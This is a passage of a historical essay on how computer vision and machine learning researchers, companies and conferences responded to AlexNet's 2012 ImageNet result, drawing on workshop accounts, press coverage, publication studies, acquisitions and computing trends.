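The result did not persuade all the researchers that afternoon. Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers remained unconvinced, but he doesn't name any. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues gave an account much nearer the time in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), the paper that introduced the detection system R-CNN. They write that people at the workshop "vigorously debated" what the result meant, and that the central issue was how far success at classifying ImageNet photographs would carry over to detecting objects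 in PASCAL VOC.

In this account, researchers disagreed only about whether the result would carry over from one way of testing image recognition to another. None of them disputed the score or offered an opinion on human-level AI.

The organisers' slides are similarly restrained. Under the heading "What we have learned", Deng and colleagues list one promising technique for each year of the contest. The techniques for 2010 and 2011 are ways of summarising an image's hand-designed features, and the one for 2012 is convolutional neural networks. On the next slide they ask, "Should we run ILSVRC 2013?" (the contest's initials). They then suggest five possible tasks, including detection in the style of PASCAL VOC, so they were already considering the test that the doubters wanted.

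Other slides suggested that the problem was far from solved. On average, the entries' five guesses missed the right answer for 88 percent of ladles and 86 percent of hatchets. The Tokyo team, which had used hand-designed features in the main contest, won a separate task that involved distinguishing 120 breeds of dog. AlexNet's team does not appear in the results for that task.

The slides are poor evidence of mood, because Li may have spoken over them with great excitement and the organisers made them before the discussion. But the organisers already knew the scores, and they presented convolutional networks as the third in a series of annual winners. The table would have given anyone who expected a new best technique every year no particular reason to think the series was about to stop.

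### The following six weeks

On 22 October 2012, days after the workshop, Andrej Karpathy published a blog post titled *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away* (Karpathy, 2012). He was then a doctoral student at Stanford, where Li ran her laboratory, and later became one of the best-known figures in deep learning. In the post, he used a single photograph to argue that computers were far from understanding pictures.

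In it, a man stands on a scale in a corridor while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. People in the background are laughing. Karpathy listed what a viewer has to know to get the joke:

- Some of the people in the picture are reflections in mirrors.
- Obama's foot is on the scale, which means working out the scene in three dimensions.
- A scale measures the force on it, so it will show too high a weight.
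- The man cannot see behind him and does not know about the foot.
- People are sensitive about their weight, so the number will confuse him, and the onlookers are laughing because they expect this.

A person does all of this in about half a second. Karpathy wrote that computer vision researchers were meanwhile testing their best methods on tasks such as ImageNet, where the program assigns one label to a whole image. He described work in the field as "specific, disconnected, and only half works", and called the state of vision and AI "pathetic" compared with what remained to be done.

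He also considered the opposing view, that a clever learning algorithm would need only enough images, video and text. He rejected it mainly because labelled photographs do not show how a scale works, and he could not see how anyone would begin to collect examples that did. He suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience of the world before it could interpret a scene as people do.

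Karpathy never mentions AlexNet in the post, so it cannot show that he considered the result and dismissed it. He was well placed to have heard of it, and he used ImageNet as an example of what the field was *not* doing. He was also open to learned features. His index of his old posts shows that he was writing about CIFAR-10, a popular test for deep learning, in April 2011, and that he spent the two years up to July 2014 looking for ways to learn visual features without labels. He was pessimistic about how far the field's methods could go and, more loosely, about timing, since he thought AI was very far off but gave no year. Someone could accept everything Krizhevsky presented in Florence and still agree with the whole post.

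By May 2015 Karpathy was training recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, to produce poetry and computer code, and writing about their "unreasonable effectiveness". His opinion of what networks could do had clearly risen, but the index does not show when, or whether image recognition had much to do with it.

On 23 November, about six weeks after the workshop, the New York Times published John Markoff's article *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, which ran on the front page of the next day's paper. Markoff (2012) reported "widespread enthusiasm" among researchers working on software that sees, listens and thinks. He spoke to both Hinton and LeCun, and LeCun told him that jumps in accuracy of this kind were "very rare indeed".

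But Markoff did not mention AlexNet's win. His evidence came from elsewhere:

- Hinton's students had won a contest in October, sponsored by the drug company Merck, in predicting which molecules would make effective drugs.
- A program from the Swiss laboratory in Lugano had beaten people at recognising traffic signs the year before. Markoff adds that the best of 32 human participants scored 99.22 percent and the program 99.46, so it beat the most careful person as well as the average one.
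- Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford had used 16,000 processors to train a network on 14 million pictures of 20,000 kinds of object. It was right only 15.8 percent of the time, but this was 70 percent better than the best earlier system.
- Richard Rashid, Microsoft's head of research, had given a lecture in China while a program transcribed his English and spoke a Mandarin translation in an imitation of his voice. Microsoft's new speech recogniser made 30 percent fewer errors than its older ones.

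Leaving out AlexNet was one reporter's choice, and Markoff may simply have thought a drug contest made a better newspaper story than a table of error rates. But he had interviewed AlexNet's senior author and the man who had reportedly called it an unequivocal turning point, and his front-page article about deep learning still didn't mention it. Readers in November 2012 learned of successes in several fields, and the account in which a single contest changed everything came later.

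The Merck result was arguably more interesting for what people believed about the range of problems deep learning could solve, because it didn't involve images. The students entered at the last minute, knew nothing specific about how the molecules bind to their targets, and had a fairly small dataset, a condition in which neural networks usually do badly. Anthony Goldbloom, who ran Kaggle, the company that organised the contest, told Markoff it was "the first time that deep learning won". That cannot be right in general, since the same article describes the 2011 traffic sign win, but he may have meant contests on Kaggle. His surprise still seems genuine.

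Hinton made the boldest claim in the article. He said that the approach "scales beautifully", and that people needed only to make the networks bigger and faster for them to improve. He stated no limit to this improvement, and Karpathy had rejected a similar claim a month earlier. Like LeCun, Hinton did not say he had changed his mind. Markoff brought up timing only as a warning, recalling that some researchers in the 1960s had expected a workable artificial intelligence within ten years, and that a wave of AI companies collapsed in the 1980s.

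### A sceptic looks back

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, is the most useful of the later witnesses because he had been sceptical of neural networks himself. In 2017 he wrote an introduction to the reprint of the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He writes that before 2012, mainstream vision researchers did not think neural networks could compete with their hand-designed features. He recalls telling Hinton that to convince vision researchers, he would need results on the real-world datasets they used.

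Malik's admission that he was wrong is easier to believe than a claim of foresight would be, because he gains nothing by it. He also likes to think that this conversation helped inspire AlexNet, which is more flattering to him. Hsu credits Ilya Sutskever, who believed that networks would improve with more data and persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet in 2011. Hsu's article is not a neutral account either, since Hinton reviewed it before publication. Both stories could be true, because Hinton had to agree to lead the project and may well have remembered what Malik wanted to see.

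Malik's condition was hard to meet because, as he says, Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC had too few images to train a large network.

He was at the Florence workshop. Everyone was impressed by the result, he recalls, but they argued about how general it was, and he lists three questions that people raised:

1. Would success at classifying whole images extend to other tasks, such as object detection?
2. Was the result fragile, or would other groups be able to replicate it?
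3. What guarantee is there that training will end in a good valley of the error surface, and not a poor one?

Within about a year, researchers had good evidence that AlexNet's success carried over to object detection. R-CNN, which Malik co-wrote, first appeared in November 2013. In a later version of the paper, Girshick and colleagues report that it scored 50.2 percent on PASCAL VOC's 2010 detection test, compared with 35.1 percent for a system that examined the same candidate regions using hand-designed features. The doubters still had a point, because researchers had to work out how to apply these networks to detection. R-CNN depended on an existing computer vision technique, selecting promising regions first. Another group's attempt to have a network predict the boxes directly scored only 30.5 percent on the 2007 test, where R-CNN scored 58.5 percent.

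Other researchers replicated AlexNet's results more quickly. Zeiler and Fergus had matched its score by the end of 2013. Girshick and colleagues, using a simplified training process, came within 2.2 percentage points of AlexNet on the stricter measure that allows only one guess per image. Malik describes training these networks as an art, but one that students and company employees could learn. In the 2000s, a French researcher had said that only five laboratories in the world could train them.

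On the third question, Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing theoretical proof that the training procedure is robust. He found the experimental evidence compelling and was content to leave the explanation to theorists while experimenters carried on. LeCun had argued nearly the same thing in his 2007 talk about non-convex loss functions. Malik had come to accept a different standard of evidence as well as a different method, and to think that the field's fears of overfitting had been "overblown".

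Malik therefore changed his mind about neural networks as a method and about how widely they could be applied within computer vision. He calls them the leading paradigm for machine learning, which suggests that he thought they were useful far beyond images too. He does not discuss human-level AI or when it might arrive.

His memory of the debate agrees with the R-CNN paper, but this is not independent confirmation, because he was one of that paper's four authors. The agreement does show that he did not invent the debate in 2017 to make the sceptics look more thoughtful. He and his colleagues had described it in print by October 2014 at the latest, when the participants could easily have contradicted them.

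### How quickly vision researchers switched

The best-known account is much simpler. In October 2014, two years after the workshop, LeCun told the journal Science that AlexNet's accuracy was so good that "everyone in machine vision dropped what they were doing" and switched to deep learning (Bohannon 2014, *Helping robots see the big picture*). LeCun was already treating AlexNet as a turning point before then. In tutorial slides from 2013, LeCun and Ranzato dated the "mainstream" design for object recognition, which used hand-designed features, from 2006 to 2012, as if it were already over.

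He was nearly right about the ImageNet classification contest, as the entries of 2013 and 2014 show. But the new method had its clearest advantage there, and the rest of the field took longer. In 2013 hand-designed features still won ImageNet's new detection task, and the network that Zeiler and Fergus tested did not beat the best method for classifying PASCAL VOC images. Girshick and colleagues note that most of the competing entries in the detection task used convolutional networks in some way, but with greatly varying results, so a team could adopt the method promptly and still not know how to make it work.

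Researchers were also still surprised in 2014, which suggests that not everyone had changed their mind in 2012. Nuit Blanche's *Deep ConvNets; "Astounding" baseline for vision* (2014), a blog post from that April, describes a paper by a group at KTH, a university in Stockholm. The group fed image features from OverFeat, a ready-made convolutional network, into a support vector machine. This kept the old two-stage design but replaced the hand-designed stage with the network. The group got such good results across several recognition tasks that they put the word "astounding" in the paper's title.

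The word alone is weak evidence, because authors like striking titles. But the blogger thought such language was rare in a technical paper, and a machine learning group in Paris arranged a meeting at short notice to hear Pierre Sermanet, OverFeat's lead developer, talk about it. Eighteen months after Florence, people who followed the subject closely were still raising their estimates of how much a network trained on one dataset could do on another.

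The switch was still fast. Convolutional networks had been unfashionable in computer vision for well over a decade, yet within about two years a leading sceptic had helped build a better detector with them and nearly every ImageNet team had adopted them. LeCun's "everyone" makes the switch sound instant and leaves out the experiments during those two years, which did much to persuade researchers. If R-CNN had failed on PASCAL VOC, the doubts expressed in Florence would have seemed justified.

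### Doubts that survived the switch

Bohannon's article, written for a special section on robots, also quotes people who still had doubts. He describes PR2, a large two-armed robot, making a sandwich. It drops a slice of bread on the toaster, the bread bounces off, and a person rushes in to help. Deep learning let the robot recognise bread, salami and a toaster, but not work out exactly where they were in relation to its moving hand, where a falling slice would land, or why an unplugged toaster wasn't working.

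Tomaso Poggio, who studied human and machine vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Bohannon that there was "a long way to go" before machines could see as well as people. He said a child can recognise a new kind of object after a couple of examples, while a network needed to train on millions of images. Poggio accepted that deep learning worked for labelling photographs but doubted how far its abilities extended beyond that. His doubts resemble Karpathy's from two years earlier, despite the progress of convolutional networks in between. Poggio also led a government-funded research centre that largely studied human vision, so he had a professional interest in the view that vision was not yet fully understood.

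Scott Phoenix and Dileep George had an even more obvious interest, because they had founded Vicarious, a start-up that was trying to build machine vision by a different method. In 2013 the company announced that its software had surpassed deep learning by solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. It kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check the claim. George told Bohannon that it would take "a few years" to pull the work together, and that the goal was a robot with the visual abilities of a three-year-old.

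George did not think deep learning would get machines to see like people, yet he hoped to have something close to a small child's vision within years. Doubting deep learning therefore did not always mean expecting slow progress. None of the other witnesses came as close to putting a date on a broad human ability, but George was a company founder expressing a hope for his own product.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was still a critic of deep learning in 2018. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) acknowledged considerable progress in recognising speech and images, and agreed that papers such as AlexNet's had reignited the field. His agreement is some evidence for that account of the revival, since it doesn't help his case. But he argued that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it, and said that he had already anticipated a "wall" in 2012. That recollection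 calls for the same caution as LeCun's, because critics can also be selective about which of their old opinions they recall. By his own account, five years of results had left his view of how far deep learning could go roughly unchanged.

Others had become much more optimistic. Marcus quotes Andrew Ng, by then a prominent advocate of deep learning, as suggesting that AI could probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Taken literally, that would include getting the joke about Obama and the scale. In 2012, Karpathy had no idea how to give a computer even a chance of doing that.

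## Changes in publications, hiring and computing after 2012

Only a handful of well-known researchers left a record of what they thought about AlexNet. Thousands of others wrote papers and changed jobs, and companies bought laboratories and computers. These choices are indirect evidence of what they believed. People usually put years of work into a method because they expect it to succeed, though they may also do it because it pays.

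### Who changed subject

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS (then called NIPS), two leading machine learning conferences. On average, these researchers had been publishing for more than ten years by 2013, which Bao and colleagues treat as the first year of the new era. They tracked everyone's papers at the two conferences until 2022 to see what happened to those who stuck to their old subjects.

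To do this they needed a number for sticking to a subject, which they call persistence. They calculated it for each year in which a researcher published:

1. They took the titles and abstracts of that year's papers, and those of all the researcher's earlier papers at the two conferences.
2. The earlier pile is usually bigger, and a short text tends to look unlike a long one whatever the two are about. So they drew a random sample from the bigger pile to match the size of the smaller.
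3. SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific papers, turned the texts into lists of numbers, in which papers on related subjects come out close together. They measured how close the two samples were.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times with new random samples and averaged the results.

The score runs from 0 to 100, and the average was about 41. A researcher who switched to deep learning for a problem she was already working on would score lower than if she had kept her old method.

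Persistent researchers were not necessarily sceptical about neural networks, since someone who had worked on them since 2005 and carried on would also count as persistent. Nor did adaptable researchers necessarily take up neural networks, as they could have left support vector machines for another unfashionable subject. Bao and colleagues found a hint of this in their data. Researchers whose work before 2013 was already close to deep learning published more afterwards and seem to have changed subject slightly less, presumably because they were already working in the right area.

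Bao and colleagues then related persistence to two kinds of success. Productivity is the number of papers a researcher published at the two conferences in a year. Impact is how those papers ranked by citations among all the papers at the same conference that year, as a percentile. In simplified form, their equation for impact is

Iᵢₜ = β₁Pᵢₜ + β₂(Pᵢₜ × Aₜ) + controls + αᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ,

where I is the impact of researcher i in year t, P is persistence, and A is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The term αᵢ is a constant for each researcher, which absorbs lasting differences such as talent. The term γₜ does the same for each year and absorbs anything that affected everybody at once. With both in place, Bao and colleagues are in effect comparing a researcher's more persistent years with the same researcher's less persistent ones. The controls cover the previous year's results and the number,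 standing and familiarity of the co-authors. What remains unexplained is ε.

Before 2013, persistence made almost no difference to impact (β₁ = −0.002). From 2013 on, the effect changed by β₂ = −0.177, for a total of −0.179. If a researcher's persistence was 40 in one year after 2013 and 50 in another, and the two years were otherwise alike, the equation predicts that her papers would rank 10 × 0.179 ≈ 1.8 percentile points lower in the second. Papers that would have ranked above 50 percent of the conference's papers would instead rank above about 48 percent. The same ten-point increase was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year.

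This effect is small. Persistence and all the controls together account for only about 3 percent of the variation in impact, so knowing that a researcher stuck to her subject barely helps predict how a particular paper of hers did. The main regression covers only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, because many published too rarely to have a score.

The result also depends on the method. In one check, Bao and colleagues paired 926 persistent researchers with 926 less persistent ones who had looked similar before 2013. The persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year, and their impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). They attribute the lack of a clear difference in impact to the cruder design, which gives each person a single label for the whole decade. This explanation may be right, but the evidence for a citation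 penalty still depends on the yearly comparisons.

Persistent researchers may have lost citations because their topics went out of fashion rather than because they had stopped learning. Bao and colleagues tested this by ranking each paper only against papers on the same topic in the same year. The penalty shrank by about a fifth, so fashion explains part of it. They could not distinguish better work from work that reviewers at these conferences happened to prefer.

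In machine learning as a whole, the penalty for researchers who continued with their old subjects was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, even though almost every ImageNet team had switched to convolutional networks by 2014. The penalty then grew, reaching −0.276 in 2022. By then there had been a decade of further successes, so the later penalty can hardly be a reaction to one image contest.

Bao and colleagues report that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly, though this holds mainly for prolific ones. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 more points of persistence, while a citation rank 50 percentile points higher was associated with less than one. Researchers who worked in large teams or kept the same co-authors also moved less. These researchers did not necessarily doubt deep learning. Someone who can reliably produce four papers a year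 on a familiar subject loses more by retraining than someone who produces one every other year, even if both drew the same conclusion from the AlexNet paper.

Their count of group members publishing at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some decline was inevitable, because everyone in the group had by definition published by 2012, and many doctoral students write a paper or two and then leave research. Those who stopped publishing there were mostly junior, with few papers and citations. Researchers' persistence before 2013 did not predict whether they would leave, so the figures do not show that deep learning drove out the more persistent ones.

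After 2013 the main machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS (then called NIPS), moved towards deep learning. In 2007 deep learning researchers had needed their own meeting because NIPS rejected their papers. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) for deep learning research, and within a few years it ranked alongside ICML and NeurIPS. Bao and colleagues picked the 50 topics most over-represented at ICLR and found that they became steadily more common at the two older conferences.

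### Who published at AI conferences

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied organisations instead of individuals. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019 and recorded the authors' employers. Ten of the conferences were about AI, including computer vision. The other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had hardly affected.

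Ahmed and Wahed treat the 2012 ImageNet result as a shock, meaning an event nobody had planned for. If firms had seen it coming, they would have moved into AI research beforehand, and comparing the years before and after would understate their response. The result was not a complete surprise, because speech researchers had already seen deep networks succeed and the Lugano group had won a traffic sign contest in 2011. To test whether firms had acted early, Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis as if the shock had come in 2009. The large technology firms showed no unusual growth in their presence at AI conferences between 2009 and 2012, which suggests that the few researchers who knew of these successes had not yet convinced their employers to act.

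The hard part is to work out what would have happened without the shock. Ahmed and Wahed used a technique called generalised synthetic control. In simplified form, it describes the number of papers Y from a group of organisations at conference i in year t as

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + ηₜ + λᵢfₜ + βNᵢₜ + θᵢₜ.

Here α is the usual level at that conference, η is whatever moved all conferences in that year, and N is the conference's total number of papers. The hidden trends f affect some conferences more than others, and λ is how strongly a given conference follows them. The model estimates the trends from the non-AI conferences and estimates λ for each AI conference from its record before 2012. Extending this pattern past 2012 gives a predicted count, and the estimated effect θ is the gap between the predicted and real counts.

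| Organisations | Papers per AI conference per year, relative to prediction |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 44.5 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40.2 more |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear difference |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear difference |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14.3 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5.6 fewer |

(In one passage Ahmed and Wahed give the drop for universities ranked 201 to 300 as 8 papers, but their results and their introduction have 14.)

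These changes are large, given that the same 46 firms averaged about 23 papers per conference per year across all the conferences and years. Large companies outside the technology business showed no increase. The same analysis of software engineering conferences also showed no effect, so the growth was not just technology firms publishing more of everything.

The average of 44.5 is misleading about when firms acted. Ahmed and Wahed found only a small effect from 2012 to 2014 and a much larger one from 2016, which reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Eight years at 44.5 add up to 356, so 2019 alone contributed roughly half of the total. A company that expanded its AI laboratory in 2018 had much more evidence to consider than AlexNet. The method can show that AI conferences diverged from the rest of computer science after 2012, but not which of the many later results persuaded anyone.

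The count also depends on who employs each author. Papers written by firms alone rose by only 8 per conference per year, while those written jointly with universities rose by 41. For example, once LeCun worked for both New York University and Facebook, every paper he wrote counted as a firm's paper, although his opinion of convolutional networks had not changed since the 1980s. When Ahmed and Wahed divided each paper among its authors and their employers, the increase for the large technology firms halved to 22 papers.

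The losses at lower-ranked universities are even weaker evidence of what researchers believed. Ahmed and Wahed argue that these universities fell behind because they could not afford the computers, the data or the people. They compared the words in the papers and concluded that large firms published more on deep learning than both elite and non-elite universities did. A professor at a university ranked 250th might have been completely convinced by AlexNet but still unable to compete with Google.

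### An earlier turn in the citations

Cardon and colleagues, who interviewed French researchers about the lean years of neural networks, also counted citations using Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They searched it for two sets of papers. The "connectionist" set, named after an older term for the neural network approach, held 106,278 publications with terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" or "deep learning". The "symbolic" set held 65,522 with terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" or "Prolog", a programming language for logic. For each period from 1935 to 2005, they counted the publications in each set that other researchers cited, adjusted for the size of the database, and took the ratio of the two counts.

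Neural networks led in the early years, and symbolic AI overtook them in the 1960s. According to Cardon and colleagues, neural networks clearly regained the lead in the mid-1990s. This seems odd at first, because Cardon and colleagues also say that the lean years for neural networks began in 1995.

Both findings can be true because support vector machines belong to neither set. The ratio compares neural networks with programs built from explicit rules, whose market had collapsed by the mid-1990s. It does not cover the choice vision researchers faced in 2010 between a neural network and a support vector machine. Some symbolic search terms, such as the programming language Lisp, may also have dropped out of use for reasons unrelated to opinions of neural networks.

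The series stops in 2005, so it cannot show whether anything happened in 2012. But it weakens the claim that AlexNet ended the dominance of symbolic AI in research, because by this measure that dominance had ended more than fifteen years earlier.

### The sale of Hinton's company

Companies reacted much faster than the conferences did. In an interview that Ahmed and Wahed quote, Krizhevsky recalled the weeks after the ImageNet results as "kind of surreal" because offers to buy the team's work arrived so quickly. He, Sutskever and Hinton had formed a company, DNNresearch, in 2012. It consisted of the three of them, and no account mentions it having anything to sell besides their skills and research.

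The journalist Cade Metz recounts the sale of Hinton's company in his book and in an article drawn from it, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (2021). Baidu, a Chinese technology company, offered Hinton $12 million, and Hinton wondered whether he could get more. On a lawyer's advice, he set up the company and auctioned it in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Metz names four bidders, who emailed their offers: Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up. Google won. It did not disclose the price at the time, but a 3M blog post gives the winning bid as $44 million.

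A company could pay $44 million for three people without being confident that deep learning would succeed. If it thought success would be worth $1 billion, to use an invented figure, $44 million would be a fair price for a 4.4 percent chance of it. Because the sale was an auction, the price also reflects the views of the most enthusiastic bidders, not the typical view in the industry. The price is less informative than the fact that four companies took part, within about two months of the Florence workshop. Several groups with money at stake had independently decided that the method might matter, while vision researchers were still arguing about whether it would work for object detection.

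Google may not have been thinking mainly about images when it bought the company. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) mentioned speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding. AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) described the firm as specialising in making machines understand what people are trying to say, and the student newspaper The Varsity's *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013) described its field as speech recognition. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, credited Hinton's work with a revolution in language understanding and translation, according to UW CSE's *Wired* (2013), a post from his department. Like Markoff's front-page article a few months earlier, these accounts did not focus mainly on the image contest.

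If these reports are a fair guide, Google believed by early 2013 that deep learning would work for speech and language at least. Most people at the workshop were unwilling to defend a claim that broad. Expecting neural networks to produce human-level AI would be a much stronger belief, since a search company can use better speech recognition even if it leads to nothing else.

Hinton had believed in neural networks for decades, so his move to Google does not show a change of mind. In a public post quoted by AFP, he wrote that he wanted to see what was possible with "very large-scale computation". Peter Norvig, one of Google's research directors, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. The Varsity quoted Hinton as saying that the deal left him and his students free to work on what they liked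 and to publish it. Google had already given $600,000 towards their research.

### Other laboratories

Facebook announced in December 2013, at the NIPS conference, that LeCun would head its new research centre. Amazon set up a machine learning laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, according to Marginally Interesting (2014), a machine learning blog whose author was trying to work out why so many companies were hiring at once. On 26 January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for around $500 million. Facebook had wanted it too, according to analysts whom the Financial Times consulted and USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* cites. (USI is a university in Lugano that shares in running Schmidhuber's laboratory, where four members of DeepMind had worked.)

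Google paid about eleven times as much for DeepMind as it had reportedly paid for Hinton's company thirteen months earlier. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind had more staff and investors to satisfy. The amount others would pay for DeepMind rose after the image contests, but its founding cannot have been a response to them, since its founders started it in 2010, before the first of the Lugano wins.

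Technology companies continued to make acquisitions. *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in The Economist, cites an estimate by the data firm Quid that technology giants, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015, four times the figure for 2010. Figures for only two years can't show whether the increase began in 2012, began earlier or came mostly in 2015. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, but a single total for that period can't show whether hiring rose after 2012.

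Competition makes all of these figures harder to interpret. Few people knew how to train deep networks, and a company that hired one also kept that person from its rivals. Even if Google thought deep learning was probably overrated, it might still pay a great deal for fear of being left behind if Facebook proved otherwise. Several companies can bid up prices this way without any of them being very confident in deep learning.

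### Computing power

Training a large network takes an enormous number of calculations. In 2018 the AI company OpenAI published an estimate of how fast AI researchers' use of computing had grown. According to Ahmed and Wahed's summary of the estimate, this use doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law, a rule of thumb for the growth of computer power. From 2012 on, it doubled every 3.4 months.

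A quantity that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent in one year and less than sixfold in five. A quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than elevenfold in one year and about 200,000-fold in five. Computers did not improve nearly that fast, so the growth had to come mostly from using more chips, choosing chips better suited to the task and running them for longer.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI systems, later dated the change in the growth of computing use to about 2010 rather than 2012. That was before AlexNet and before any of the contest wins by Cireşan's group in Lugano. On that dating, AlexNet did not start the change. People had begun to use much more computing before there was a famous result to encourage them, and the extra computing helped to produce that result. The history of the method fits the earlier date better. Cardon and colleagues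 mention a 2009 experiment in which graphics chips trained a neural network up to 70 times faster than before, and Cireşan's group also used graphics chips to train its winning entries.

The two dates are only two years apart, and the evidence for either is probably thin. Dating a change in a trend takes many data points on both sides, and few systems in the early years were large enough to count, so the choice of which to include can move the date. For example, if AlexNet is the first modern system on the list, the change will tend to appear at AlexNet.

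The growth rate also depends on what is measured. Cardon and colleagues repeat a textbook estimate that the number of artificial neurons in a network doubles every 2.4 years, or grows 33 percent a year, which is far less than an elevenfold increase. However, the number of calculations also depends on how many connections each neuron has, how many examples the network trains on and how often it goes through them.

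OpenAI's description of the hardware gives a better idea of when people began spending heavily. As Ahmed and Wahed summarize it, training on graphics chips was uncommon until 2014. Between 2014 and 2016 researchers commonly used 10 to 100 of them at once, whereas AlexNet had been trained on two. From 2016 some researchers could use chips designed for neural networks. Ahmed and Wahed also quote an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, cost $35 million, more than a third of the annual budget of the world's largest robotics laboratory.

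A company that spends $35 million on one program must have some confidence that more computing will improve it, though a program that beats the world's best Go players is also good publicity. Hinton had said in November 2012 that more computing would improve neural networks, and by the second half of the decade a few companies were acting as though they agreed. Only the richest could act on this belief, so modest spending in 2013 is weak evidence of doubt. Most laboratories could not have bought a hundred graphics chips even if they had wanted them.

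### Switching without a change of mind

A researcher who moves to deep learning may have concluded that neural networks will achieve much more. She may also have noticed that deep learning papers get cited, that Google is hiring, or that her students want to work only on deep learning. Her move is weaker evidence of that conclusion the more people would have moved without reaching it.

Suppose that half of all researchers think neural networks have great reach, and that 90 percent of those people switch. If the rewards are so good that 80 percent of the doubters switch too, then among the switchers the believers make up

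0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53 percent,

hardly more than the half they started from. If only 20 percent of the doubters switch, the share is 82 percent. The numbers are invented, but the rewards did change in this direction. In 2009 a researcher who trained convolutional networks could expect rejected papers and no call from Google, so most of those who did it anyway probably meant it. By 2016 the same choice could lead to a salary in the millions. The later switchers are much more numerous, and each of them is much weaker evidence.

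Many users of deep learning were newcomers who had not switched from another method. Cardon and colleagues describe how free, easy-to-use software opened the field to data scientists and self-taught programmers, who had no memory of the years when neural networks were ridiculed. These newcomers added to the count of deep learning papers, just as first-time teams added to the number of ImageNet entries.

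Beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive are even harder to infer from what people did. A doctoral student picks a method that will work for the next four or five years, and a company wants a better product before its competitors have one. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 has the same reason to sort photographs with a convolutional network as someone who expects it in 2140, and both would publish the same papers and take the same job at Facebook.

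## Why the 2012 ImageNet result persuaded people when earlier wins had not

Deep networks had been winning contests for three years before AlexNet. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* lists eight official wins for Schmidhuber's laboratory between 2009 and 2012, starting with contests in French and Arabic handwriting recognition. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 survey, lists Microsoft's 2011 speech recognition system alongside AlexNet as a highlight of the early 2010s. Yet most vision researchers changed their methods only after the 2012 ImageNet result.

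Dotan and Milli point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020) that winning a contest cannot fully explain why the 2012 result persuaded people, since earlier winners had far less effect. They quote Matthew Zeiler, who won the 2013 ImageNet challenge, recalling "very promising results in speech recognition" that "didn't take off publicly as much".

Vision researchers could at least have heard about the earlier wins. In March 2012 Schmidhuber circulated an announcement that listed them and linked to a talk at Google. That summer Cireşan and colleagues presented their work at the CVPR conference. Their abstract began by claiming that traditional methods could not match people at recognising handwritten digits or traffic signs, but that their networks could.

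### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

In his 2021 article, Schmidhuber says that his group's network, which he calls DanNet after Dan Cireşan, triggered the revolution in convolutional networks in 2011. He describes AlexNet as "similar" and says it "joined the party" later. He claims both that his group's work came first and that it caused the change, and the evidence for the two claims is very different.

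Schmidhuber is largely right about who came first. Machine Learning FAQ's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* notes that most people think of AlexNet, but that Cireşan's group published a year earlier. It also cites convolutional networks that other researchers trained on graphics processors in 2006, 2009 and 2010, with less flexible programs. Schmidhuber mentions the 2006 work, which sped up a shallow network by a factor of four, while his group sped up deep ones by a factor of 60. He claims that DanNet was the first deep and fast convolutional network to win computer vision contests, and nobody seems to have refuted this.

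Schmidhuber's claim that his group's earlier wins changed minds is weaker. He cites press coverage, the CVPR paper and great interest from industry, including work on detecting defects in steel for the manufacturer ArcelorMittal. But more than a year after his group won the traffic sign contest, only one of the six teams in the 2012 ImageNet challenge relied on a convolutional network. A year after AlexNet, the vast majority did. However, the CVPR paper appeared only about three months before AlexNet won, and it might have persuaded people by 2013 anyway.

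If AlexNet and DanNet were as similar as Schmidhuber says, a new technique can't explain much of the difference in their reception. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research based on interviews and publication data, Koch and Peterson also see little new in AlexNet's design, which they call nearly identical to a 1989 network of LeCun's. They think the novelty was that a large network trained on graphics processors had far outperformed every other approach on a high-profile benchmark.

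### The dataset, the margin and the rules

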